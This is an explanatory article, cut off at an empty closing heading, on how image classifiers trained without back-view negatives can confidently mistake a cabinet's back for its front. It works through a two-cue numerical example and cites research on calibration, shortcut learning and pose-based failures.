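# How missing negative examples make image classifiers confuse opposite views with high confidence

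## How a classifier learns from positive and negative examples

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label. The simplest kind answers one yes-or-no question and learns to do so from images that people have labelled. If the "no" images are all of one sort, the classifier may accept, with near-certainty, a view from the side opposite the correct one. Versions of this error occur in object pose estimation, 3D reconstruction, driving and robot learning.

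Before a robot reaches for a cabinet's handles, it must use a classifier to determine from one camera image whether it is facing the cabinet's front. To train the classifier, the robot's builders photograph the cabinet many times. They label the images that show the front squarely "yes" (the positives) and all the others "no" (the negatives). Training then adjusts the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its output matches the labels.

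### Near misses and hard negatives

A near miss is a negative that differs only slightly from a positive. For the cabinet, it might be the front view rotated by 20 to 40 degrees. The idea goes back to Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1970 described a program that learned what an arch is from scenes of toy blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes its steps. The program first stores a description of one arch, in which two upright blocks support a third. A teacher then presents two uprights that touch each other and labels the scene "not an arch". Since only one thing has changed, the program adds one condition, that the uprights must not touch. From a scene in which the top block has lost its supports, it learns that the uprights must support the top block.

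The program allows any variation that no near miss has ruled out. The finished description sets no condition on the shape of the uprights, so Minsky and Papert expected the program to accept uprights whatever their shape. They also warned that the concept depends heavily on which examples the teacher picks and in what order.

Near misses are easy to record because the robot is already in front of the cabinet, so an operator only has to turn it slightly and keep recording. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) gathered data in much this way for *PAKT*, their work at NVIDIA on training robots for assembly tasks. An operator steered the arm through short runs and held down a button while the part was properly in place. Frames recorded with the button down became positives and the rest became negatives, giving about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each task. They deliberately included half-inserted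 and crooked parts among the negatives because such examples reduce false positives, which are inputs that a classifier accepts but should reject.

Near misses also sharpen the boundary between yes and no. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on language models answering school science questions. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" is a plausible wrong answer, while a phrase about playing the piano is unrelated. Training on correct answers alone raised one model's accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding plausible wrong answers as negatives raised it to 81%, while adding unrelated text raised it to only about 70%.

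A hard negative is a negative that the current classifier wrongly accepts or nearly accepts. For example, *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) uses a detector's own false positives as hard negatives. Near misses often start out hard and become easy once the classifier has learned to reject them. A view of the back of the cabinet is not a near miss, because the camera has moved halfway around, but it is still a hard negative if the classifier accepts it. Checking this requires a photo of the back.

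Researchers disagree about how much easy negatives matter. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey of text search, describes randomly drawn negatives as mostly easy and a weak signal for learning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured how well a text model separated matching from non-matching answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.650 after training without negatives, 0.705 with random negatives and 0.759 with hard ones. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) examined image models that learn by telling one image from others, and found that the hardest 5% of negatives were necessary and sufficient, while the easy 95% were neither. But *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) warns that too much weight on hard negatives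 makes a model learn subtle, unimportant variations, and recommends mixing easy and hard negatives.

This doesn't support collecting only near misses. The hardest 5% of a varied pool can include anything the model confuses with the right answer, even if it looks very different to a person. But if the pool contains only slight rotations, there are no back views to select.

### Logit, confidence and loss

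The classifier's raw score for an image is a single number z, the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns it into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number p is the confidence that the answer is yes, so a value near 0 is a firm no. A logit of 0 gives a p of 0.5, a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01. Whoever uses the classifier chooses a threshold, and a p above it counts as acceptance. Johannsmeier and Narang set their threshold at 0.85, a logit of about 1.7.

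Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a positive and y = 0 for a negative, the loss on one image is

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

If the classifier gives a true front view a probability of 0.99, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If it gives 0.99 to a rotated view labeled "no", the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so the confident mistake produces a loss about 460 times as large.

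Training lowers the average of this loss over the N training images:

L = (1/N) × (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image N)

Training adjusts the classifier in small steps. For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is proportional to p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). A negative scored at 0.99 therefore produces a gradient 99 times as large as one scored at 0.01, so the classifier learns much more from hard negatives, which it wrongly scores high, than from easy ones.

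An image that is absent from the training set adds no term to the loss. If the back of the cabinet is absent, the loss is the same whether the classifier would give it 0.01 or 0.99. The classifier still returns a number for that image, because it applies the same weights to every input, but those weights were fitted only to other images. The number is often right, but the loss includes no penalty when it is wrong.

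### What a confidence of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. People tend to read 0.9 as "nine chances in ten", which is correct only if the classifier is calibrated. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) gives the standard illustration that of 100 predictions made at 0.9, 90 should be correct. For the robot, nine in ten of the images that score 0.9 should show the front.

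Training does not guarantee that a neural network will be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a small, older five-layer network was well calibrated on a standard set of photographs, but a 110-layer network was not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated, so an accurate network need not be overconfident on familiar images.

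Calibration is an average over the test images, though, so it depends on which images are included. Suppose the builders test the classifier only on fronts and slight rotations and find it perfectly calibrated. That result does not measure its calibration on back views, so the classifier could give every back view 0.99 without changing the test result.

Adjusting the confidences after training does not help much either. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same constant, which the builders tune on held-out images. With a constant of 2, a front view and a mistaken back view that both scored 0.99 would both drop to 0.91. The scores would still be equal, and both would still be above 0.5, the threshold for a "yes".

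For a long time, researchers tested calibration methods mainly on images from the same source as the calibration images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, from ordinary photographs to mammograms, and tested them after real changes of scanner, place or population. For single models, adding a few images of unrelated textures to the calibration set gave the best calibration after the change, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on the original kind of image. This method is useful when inputs drift, but it gives builders an estimate only for the changes they tested, which may not include a view of the back of the cabinet.

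### Coverage and blind spots

Coverage is how much of the range of inputs a classifier receives in use is represented in its training data, so it depends on how the classifier is used. In the assembly tasks of Johannsmeier and Narang, the robot began each attempt within 2 centimetres and about 3 degrees of a fixed starting pose (the position and orientation of its gripper), so there was little chance of the classifier receiving a view of the socket from behind. By contrast, a robot that moves around a room can approach a cabinet from any direction. Complete coverage is unattainable in most settings because, as *Learning detectors quickly using structured covariance matrices* (2014) points out, every sub-window of every image without the object is a valid negative.

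A classifier may correctly label images unlike any in its training data, so a gap in coverage is not always harmful. A blind spot is a region of inputs without training coverage where the classifier is both wrong and confident. Calibration on familiar images does not remove such regions. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated all its classifiers before searching for confident mistakes, so that any it found would be systematic errors rather than artefacts of poor calibration.

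*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network makes high-confidence predictions far from its training data. A ReLU network consists of units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, and the function it computes has finitely many flat pieces. Far enough out in almost any direction, the last piece extends to infinity. Along it, the gap between the class scores keeps growing with distance, and the confidence in one class approaches 1. The proof needs a mild condition on the weights. It also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values are limited, so, as Hein and colleagues say, it does not directly apply to images. The back of a cabinet is also not "far away" in their sense. Still, the result is a reason not to presume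 that an unfamiliar input will lower a network's confidence. Networks of another type, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, do return to a confidence near 0.5 far from their data.

### Three situations that look alike

Suppose the robot stands behind the cabinet and the classifier returns 0.98. From outside, three quite different situations look like this.

The features that distinguish the cabinet's front from its back may be plainly visible, but the classifier didn't need them to separate the training examples. The doors appear in every positive and in every negative, where the cabinet is rotated by 20 to 40 degrees. Only the slant of the outline separates the two groups, so a classifier that relies on slant alone reaches a low loss. Such a classifier would also label a straight-on view of the back as positive, because its outline has no slant.

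*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) documented this effect in text. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the training data paired each example with a minimally edited copy that had a different label. In a simplified linear model, a feature that the editors leave alone occurs equally under both labels, so the model treats it as irrelevant, however reliable it is. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal (measured as a squared length), training on the edited data can produce a worse model than training on unedited data. Experiments with a real language model showed the same pattern. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits that changed a negation. On the negation edits, a model trained on the same number of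 ordinary examples scored 69%, and one trained on a broader kind of edit, the replacement of whole phrases, scored 67%. These percentages are for sentences and are little guide to how often a classifier would confuse views of a cabinet, but the mechanism requires only a feature that stays constant across both labels.

A classifier may also confuse opposite views because the detail that distinguishes them is too faint in its input. Classifiers often work on much smaller images than the camera produces. Johannsmeier and Narang's cameras produced images of 1280 by 720 pixels, and their network took in 128 by 128. If a whole frame is shrunk that far, every ten pixels across become one, and a cabinet handle 8 pixels wide nearly disappears. Adding more back views to the training set will not restore that detail.

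Finally, different views may give the same image. *Targeted Hard Sample Synthesis Based on Estimated Pose and Occlusion Error* (2024) describes a nearly symmetric machine part whose orientation shows only in a slit. If the slit is covered, the image no longer determines the pose. A cabinet with identical plain panels on the front and back would be another such case. If half of the identical training images are labelled "yes" and half "no", the loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69 per image. If the training set contains only the fronts, the classifier's confidence rises towards 1 for both sides. When either orientation is acceptable, the labels can allow for both. *Sparse Multi-Object Render-and-Compare* (2023), for example, takes an object's symmetry into account in determining whether a pose is correct.

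A developer can find out why a classifier confuses front and back views by trying fixes in turn. Adding labelled back views to the training data fixes the problem if the input images already showed the difference but the classifier didn't need it to fit the original training examples. If that doesn't work, larger input images may help. If a person can't tell front from back in the full-resolution picture either, the classifier needs information from another source.

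### Judging one image and searching among many

So far the robot has judged only the image in front of it. Many systems instead generate a large number of candidates, score each with a classifier, and keep the best. *ADen* (2024), a method for working out camera positions from a few photographs, uses one network to propose many poses and another to assign each a probability. Object detectors do something similar, and according to *Holistic Fine-grained GGS Characterization* (2022), they usually have to evaluate 10,000 to 100,000 regions per image to find a few that matter.

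A classifier's error rate matters more when a robot uses it to score many candidates. A classifier that wrongly accepts one bad input in a thousand will seldom mislead a robot that checks a single input, but it will accept ten out of 10,000 bad candidates on average. Keeping the candidate with the highest score then favours whichever one the classifier overrates most.

The threshold also doesn't affect a search, which returns its highest-scoring candidate even if every score is low. Because the sigmoid preserves order, the result depends only on the ranking of the logits, which temperature scaling doesn't change.

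Whether a blind spot causes errors depends largely on the search range, the set of inputs from which candidates may come. If the robot compares only viewpoints within 40 degrees of the front, a blind spot at the back has no effect. If it compares viewpoints all the way round, a single view from behind that scores 0.99 is enough to beat a true front view that scores 0.98.

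## A worked example of a classifier that never saw the back

This constructed example shows how a classifier can give a view from behind a score of 0.99. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured on a real cabinet. The example represents each image with two numbers, so readers can check every step with a calculator.

### Two cues

Let t be the camera's angle from the front of the cabinet, so that 0 degrees is the front, 90 the side and 180 the back. From each image the classifier gets two cues:

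outline = cos 2t

faint cue = 0.2 cos t

The outline represents the cabinet's overall shape. It is 1 from the front, falls to −1 from the side and returns to 1 from the back, because a box has the same outline from the front and the back. The faint cue represents a small detail that differs between front and back, such as the handles. It is 0.2 from the front and −0.2 from the back.

The positives lie within 10 degrees of the front, and the near misses lie 20 to 40 degrees from it, on both sides. The two groups are the same size, and each is spread evenly over its range. The training set has nothing beyond 40 degrees. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the resulting logit through the sigmoid function. Training adjusts only the two weights and the constant.

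Either cue alone would separate the positives from the near misses perfectly. The outline is at least 0.940 on every positive and at most 0.766 on every near miss. The faint cue is at least 0.197 on the positives and at most 0.188 on the near misses. A classifier that relied only on the faint cue would fit the training data and also reject the back, where that cue is −0.2, but training doesn't find this solution.

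### Why training neglects the faint cue

Suppose training starts with both weights and the constant at zero, so every image gets a confidence of 0.5. The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the cue's average over the positives and its average over the near misses. For the outline, the averages are 0.98 and 0.49, a difference of 0.49. For the faint cue, they are 0.199 and 0.172, a difference of 0.027. After this step, the outline's weight is therefore about 18 times the faint cue's.

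Longer training doesn't correct this. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a flat boundary can separate a linear classifier's training examples, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. In the example, the closest opposing images are the views at 10 and 20 degrees. They differ by 0.174 in the outline and 0.009 in the faint cue, so the maximum-margin solution weights the outline about 19 times as heavily as the faint cue.

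That figure is for the standard maximum-margin solution, which does not penalize the constant. Soudry and colleagues point out that the limit is different if training treats the constant as one more weight, as programmers commonly do. For the cabinet, the weights then tend towards a ratio of 11.6 to −0.8. The faint cue gets a slightly negative weight, so the back would score a little higher than the front. In either case, the distance from the final direction shrinks very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, so real training stops well before the limit.

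*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines it as the fraction of examples in which the cue's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue. In the cabinet's training images, both cues are perfectly predictive once shifted by a suitable constant, but the outline is far more available.

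A cue's availability affects the logit twice. A cue k times as strong gets k times the weight in the first step, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by a cue k times as large, so the effect on the logit grows with k squared. With an outline weight of 40 and the 18-to-1 ratio, a faint cue of 0.2 cos t separates the logits for front and back by only 0.88. A cue of cos t, five times as strong, would separate them by about 22, and the classifier would firmly reject the back after training on the same near misses. The break-even strength is about 0.5. Near misses alone can therefore be enough if the distinguishing detail is prominent, which is one reason a gap in coverage often does no harm.

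This example appears to conflict with the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear classifiers show little bias towards the more available cue. But the two classes in their data overlapped, and each cue was right at most 90% of the time. When classes overlap, the loss has a single best set of weights, and a larger weight can make up for a weaker cue. The classes in the cabinet's training images don't overlap, so many different weightings bring the loss close to zero, and the relative strength of the cues determines which weighting training approaches.

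Once the classifier can sort the images by outline, it also has little left to learn from. The factor p − y in each image's gradient has size 0.5 at the start and at most about 0.03 once it can do this. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in neural networks. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization didn't change this.

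More near misses would not help either, on the account that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give of how networks choose between features. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, whose length is

cost of describing the model + N × (average extra cost of its errors per example)

where N is the number of training examples. A complicated but accurate feature replaces a simple one when N is large enough for the saving on errors to pay for the extra complexity. But the outline makes no errors on near misses. Multiplying N by ten multiplies a saving of almost nothing. Marty and colleagues add that more varied training conditions can bring the switch forward, because they give the reliable feature a larger advantage.

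### The classifier's confidence all the way round

Take a trained classifier with the logit

z = 40(cos 2t − 0.855) + 2.2(0.2 cos t − 0.2)

The weights, 40 and 2.2, are in the 18-to-1 ratio. The value 0.855 puts the boundary about halfway between the outlines at 10 and 20 degrees.

| Angle | In the training set? | Outline | Faint cue | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes, positive | 1.000 | 0.200 | 5.80 | 0.997 |
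| 10° | yes, positive | 0.940 | 0.197 | 3.38 | 0.97 |
| 20° | yes, near miss | 0.766 | 0.188 | −3.58 | 0.03 |
| 40° | yes, near miss | 0.174 | 0.153 | −27.4 | near 0 |
| 90° | no | −1.000 | 0.000 | −74.6 | near 0 |
| 170° | no | 0.940 | −0.197 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 180° | no | 1.000 | −0.200 | 4.92 | 0.993 |

The classifier was trained on neither side nor back views, yet it rejects the side and accepts the back. The outline from the side differs from the positives even more than the near misses do, so the classifier correctly rejects it based on what it learned from slight rotations. The outline from the back matches the positives again. The blind spot extends about 14 degrees to either side of the back, where the cues that training emphasised return to the values they have at the front.

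The faint cue lowers the back's logit by 0.88. The cue's weight would have to exceed 14.5, nearly seven times its trained value, to bring the confidence on the back below 0.5.

Measured by the two cues, the back is closer to the front than the 30-degree near miss is, so the proofs about confidence far from the training data don't explain the high confidence at the back. Stopping training too early doesn't explain it either, because the confidence would rise to 0.99995 if further training doubled both weights and kept the boundary in place.

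### Why an ordinary held-out test misses the gap

Developers usually train on some of their labelled images and measure accuracy on the rest. For the cabinet, the test images are more fronts and near misses. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets every one right. A test set a thousand times as large would give the same score, because it would still contain no view from behind.

A second classifier is identical except that its faint cue has a weight of 30. At 0, 10 and 20 degrees, its confidence is 0.997, 0.96 and 0.02, compared with 0.997, 0.97 and 0.03 for the original. Both get a perfect score on the held-out test. But at the back, the second classifier's confidence is 0.002, while the original's is 0.993.

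D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. They examined systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Even a change of random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights, could alter performance under new conditions while leaving the held-out score the same. In the cabinet example, however, training favours the outline every time, so repeating it with new seeds and comparing the results would not expose the error, though it might in a less predictable network.

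A stress test, which is a set of inputs chosen to check one required behaviour, exposes the problem. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds, including tests that alter an input in a known way and compare the outputs before and after. The builders would photograph the cabinet from the front, turn it 180 degrees, photograph it again, and check that the classifier's answer changes, but to design this test they would need to have already thought of the back.

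In active learning, developers commonly ask people to label the images about which a classifier is least certain. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) explains why this can miss confident errors, using a classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence because its training images were unrepresentative. In the smooth two-cue example, however, confidence passes through 0.5 at about 14 degrees from the back, so active learning would pick out views there if the pool of unlabelled images included some. A pool from the same recording sessions as the training set would not include any.

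### How much error a gap in coverage can cause

Let q be the share of inputs in use that fall in the uncovered region, and let e be the error rate on the others. Whatever the classifier does in the uncovered region, it can't be wrong more than 100% of the time there. Therefore

error in use ≤ (1 − q)e + q

If e is 1% and 5% of the robot's images come from uncovered directions, the error rate is at most 5.95%. A held-out test can estimate e if its images resemble the covered images the robot sees in use, but it can't estimate q, which depends on where the robot goes.

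*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the case with e = 0. If a learner makes no mistakes on the inputs it has observed, its total error is at most the probability of meeting an input it has not observed. The paper also shows why no learner can do better in general. The rules "accept the front" and "accept the front or the back" give the same label to every image in the cabinet's training set. A learner therefore receives the same data whichever rule is correct, and whatever it returns will be wrong for at least one of them. The paper proves a general version for infinitely many possible inputs. Given any set of more than two possible rules and any number of training examples, one can choose which inputs to reveal so that every learner fails on at least one rule.

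The bound is a worst case and is often loose. If a robot is equally likely to view the cabinet from any direction, and everything within 40 degrees of the front counts as covered, q is 78%, so the bound allows an error rate of at least 78%. Beyond 40 degrees, however, the example's classifier is wrong only in the 29 degrees or so around the back, which is 8% of all directions. It classifies the sides correctly without having seen them. But if the robot always starts behind the cabinet and looks straight at it, q and the error rate are both 100%.

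A classifier that could recognise uncovered inputs might decline to answer. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) considers this option, with a fixed penalty for each refusal that is smaller than the penalty for an error. If the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of that for an error, the worst case in the example with q = 5% drops from 5.95% to the equivalent of 1.45%. However, it is hard to know which inputs are uncovered. Refusing whenever the training data do not settle the label can mean refusing every input, even when the classifier is used on the same kind of inputs it was trained on.

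### Picking the highest score

The bound applies only to single judgments. If the back makes up 1% of the views a robot encounters, it can cause an error in at most 1% of those judgments. But a search that goes all the way round the cabinet includes a view of the back every time, so the bound doesn't limit how often such searches fail.

With the logits in the table, the front still wins, by 5.80 to 4.92. But real scores vary with lighting, glare and the exact framing. Suppose that each logit has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and compare only the two peaks, at 0 and 180 degrees. The difference between two such logits has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The back wins when the noise overturns a lead of 0.88, and the probability of this is

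Φ(−0.88 / 1.41) ≈ 0.27

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The search picks the wrong side about 27% of the time. With half as much noise the figure is 11%, and with twice as much it is 38%.

This noise hardly matters on single images, because a front view's logit would have to fall by 5.8 standard deviations before the classifier rejected the view. The margin between fronts and near misses is wide, but telling front from back depends on the small part of the score that the faint cue contributes.

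The mix of candidates also affects which view wins. If a search draws ten candidates from directly behind and only one from directly in front, each with its own noise, a back view wins about 71% of the time. Having more back views makes it more likely that noise will give one of them a high score. On average, the best of ten equally good candidates scores 1.5 above its noise-free logit.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it in choosing policies, such as who gets which treatment. Even when a model is highly accurate on its training data, picking the option with the best predicted result tends to exploit the model's errors, so the predicted result is better than the real one.

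Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied the same problem in language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, and a second model, trained to estimate quality, picks the one it scores highest. On school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and later fell, although the winning answers' scores kept rising. Huang and colleagues proved that accuracy must deteriorate once N is large enough, because a larger sample includes more of the rare answers that the scoring model badly overrates. The proof holds even if the scoring model is accurate on average. For the cabinet, likewise, one bad candidate can often win even when the average error over all candidates is low.

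### Two repairs

The builders can add photographs of the back, labelled "no", to the training set. The existing classifier gives each one a confidence of 0.993, so each has a loss of about 4.9. The average loss over the original training images is about 0.005. If one image in a hundred is a back view, the average rises to about 0.055, and nearly all of it comes from the back views.

Lowering the outline's weight would reduce that loss, but it would also make the classifier worse at separating fronts from near misses. Raising the faint cue's weight would reduce the loss without this problem. The cue differs by 0.4 between front and back, about 15 times its average difference between positives and near misses. In the maximum-margin solution, the ratio between the two weights falls from about 19 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

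Suppose retraining leaves the outline's weight at 40 and raises the faint cue's weight to about 30. The logit at the back becomes 5.8 − 30 × 0.4 = −6.2, a confidence of 0.002. The front's confidence stays at 0.997. In a search with the same noise as before, the front's logit now leads by 12 instead of 0.88, and the back practically never wins.

The builders could instead leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the search to views within 90 degrees of the front. The logit has only one peak in that range, so the search cannot select the back. The classifier would still give the back a score of 0.993. This repair requires a rough estimate of where the front is before the search begins, so how well it works in practice depends on how reliable that estimate is.

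### When the cue is noisy or missing

Raising the faint cue's weight worked because the cue was exact. In a real image, a small detail may be blurred or partly hidden, and a larger weight amplifies the resulting noise along with the signal. Suppose the measured cue has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, as large as the cue itself. Even the best possible classifier would confuse front and back in about 16% of images if the two views were equally common and it had no other information.

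*Ultimate3D* (2026) reports a similar error in real models, which handle both images and text and were trained to describe a camera's position relative to an object. After training, all three models still reversed front and back in some images where the two were barely distinguishable. These images illustrate a type of failure, so they don't show how often it occurs. They also don't show whether the distinguishing detail was too faint to use or the models had learned to give it too little weight.

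Without the faint cue, the logit becomes 40(cos 2t − 0.855). Since cos 2t has the same value at t and at 180 − t, every front view has a matching back view with an identical score. No set of negatives can change this, because any function of the outline returns the same output for both views. If the training set contains nine front views labelled "yes" for every matching back view labelled "no", the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9 for both. Adding back views therefore lowers the classifier's confidence equally for the front and the back.

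A search through all 360 degrees would pick the wrong side half the time. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025), a test of how well models judge the orientation of objects, allows for such cases. The correct answer to which way an object faces may be "Cannot be determined" when many of its rotations give indistinguishable images, as with a sphere or a uniform cylinder.

Restricting the search still works without the faint cue because it uses information from outside the image, such as the robot's record of how far it has driven around the cabinet.

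### What two cues leave out

A deep network builds thousands of features from pixels rather than receiving two ready-made cues, and this can make the neglect worse. Hermann and colleagues found that adding one nonlinear layer to a linear classifier produced a bias towards the more available cue, and that greater depth increased it. They also trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. The same bias could favour a cabinet's outline, which takes up far more of the picture than its handles do.

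A network can ignore part of an image completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. None of the networks used the photograph. Replacing it with a different one didn't change their answers, and the same was true of larger networks and ensembles. The 2026 work also reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph, which treats the leading components of what a network learns as its most important features.

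A network may represent a cue internally even if it ignores that cue in its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images where the background always matched the bird. Accuracy was 38% on the worst group of test images, which included birds against mismatched backgrounds. With the same birds on plain grey, accuracy for the worse of the two classes was 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its answers when the two conflicted. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images where the background does not predict the type of bird, can make the network rely more on the bird and less on the background.

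If the same holds for the cabinet, a modest number of back views might be enough to repair a large network. More fronts and near misses would not help, because the two cues agree in them. The repair may work less well for the cabinet, though, because the outline is perfectly reliable in its training images. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the neglected cue less well when the easy cue was perfectly reliable and much simpler, as when digits were paired with photographs. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise found retraining the last layer insufficient for very strong misleading cues, possibly because the earlier layers had lost some of the information.

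Many classifiers start from a network already trained on millions of varied images, and its features may supply the missing distinction. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested this by training simple decoders to work out the viewing direction from a single computer-generated image of two spheres. The training views came from a limited set of camera positions. Some decoders received measurements of the spheres' shapes and shadows, and others received the internal features of one of eight pretrained networks.

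Near the training cameras, the best decoder that used measurements was off by about 2 degrees, as accurate as any decoder that used pretrained features. At positions well away from those cameras, its error rose to 63 degrees. A simpler decoder, which used only the spheres' shapes, was off by 102 degrees, worse than the 90 degrees expected from guessing, so its answers tended to be reversed. For seven of the eight pretrained networks, decoders that used the network's features were off by only 6 to 8 degrees. The positions were new to the decoders, but the networks may have seen similar views in pretraining, which would have supplied the coverage that the decoders' own training set lacked.

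The advantage was less reliable with scans of real household objects. Decoders trained on a single pair of objects were accurate to a few degrees near their training cameras but failed further away. When decoders were trained across many pairs, features from two networks still did better than the measurements at new positions, but features from two others gave errors above 90 degrees.

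## Familiar objects seen from unfamiliar angles

The cabinet classifier is a made-up example, but researchers have tested real networks on objects in poses that their training photographs rarely show. In most of these tests, the network has to name the object, so the correct answer is the same from every side. A classifier that checks for the front of a cabinet must instead give different answers for the front and the back. The naming tests therefore show how networks handle unfamiliar poses, but they don't measure how often a network mistakes a view for its opposite.

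### Searching for poses that cause errors

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to look for failures in Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled images, and the network classifies about 77% of its test photographs correctly. The researchers bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that the network recognised well in ordinary poses. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and the rest were other street objects.

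For each object, a program repeatedly sampled three rotation angles from the full circle and a position within the camera's field of view. It rendered the object in that pose on a plain grey background and recorded Inception-v3's classification. This produced three million images per object, a million under each of three lighting settings. Accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%, with a range from 0.3% for a jeep to 50% for an umbrella.

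The 3% figure comes from random poses, which include buses lying on their roofs and trucks so distant that they fill little of the picture. Most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues also tested the same object models in ordinary conditions, keeping each object upright at a normal distance and turning it all the way round its vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees. Inception-v3 was right on 83% of these images, with an average confidence of 0.78. Some of this success came from choosing object models that the network already recognised. Still, the views came from all sides, including close to directly behind, and such views are common in ImageNet. Rear views therefore do not explain the network's low accuracy on random poses.

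Most errors in the random search also had low confidence, with a median of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct answers. With 1,000 categories, 0.21 can easily be the highest score. Errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 were much less common, but they occurred throughout the range of angles and positions, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels at that level.

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took the 50 most frequent wrong labels and deliberately searched for a pose that would produce each one. They started from the best of 300 random poses and adjusted it in small steps to raise the wrong label's score. This method had a median success rate of 92%, compared with 78% for random search. A system that searches for the highest-scoring pose can produce the same errors even if nobody intends it to.

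The renderings could have caused the errors, so the researchers also collected 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced each pose with a 3D model. When a photograph showed an unusual pose, the network misclassified 98.3% of the reproductions too.

Other networks also failed on images that Inception-v3 had misnamed with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet, an older network trained on the same photographs, got 99.9% of them wrong, and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. These figures are weaker evidence of shared errors than they seem, because AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of random poses of these objects. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, gives better evidence. It got 94% of upright views of 13 of the objects right, but failed on 75.5% of the images that had fooled Inception-v3.

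Gaps in the training photographs are a plausible common cause of these errors. Alcorn and colleagues compared a sample of the misnamed images with all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the object's category, and the closest matches did not show similar poses. They also left open the possibility that the networks are fragile even near familiar poses. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network recognised was typically enough to cause an error.

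Finally, Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified images of each of the 30 objects. On new random poses of the same objects, the error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other 3D models of the same kinds of object, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, and the rate of errors made with confidence above 0.7 fell from 48.2% to 33.3%. The network had learned new poses of particular objects but little about what buses in general look like from below. They suspected that the network could classify the added images by their grey background and a few superficial features, and that using many more 3D models might have produced better results. Similarly, training a classifier on back views of one cabinet may not teach it to reject the back of another.

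### Larger networks and more photographs

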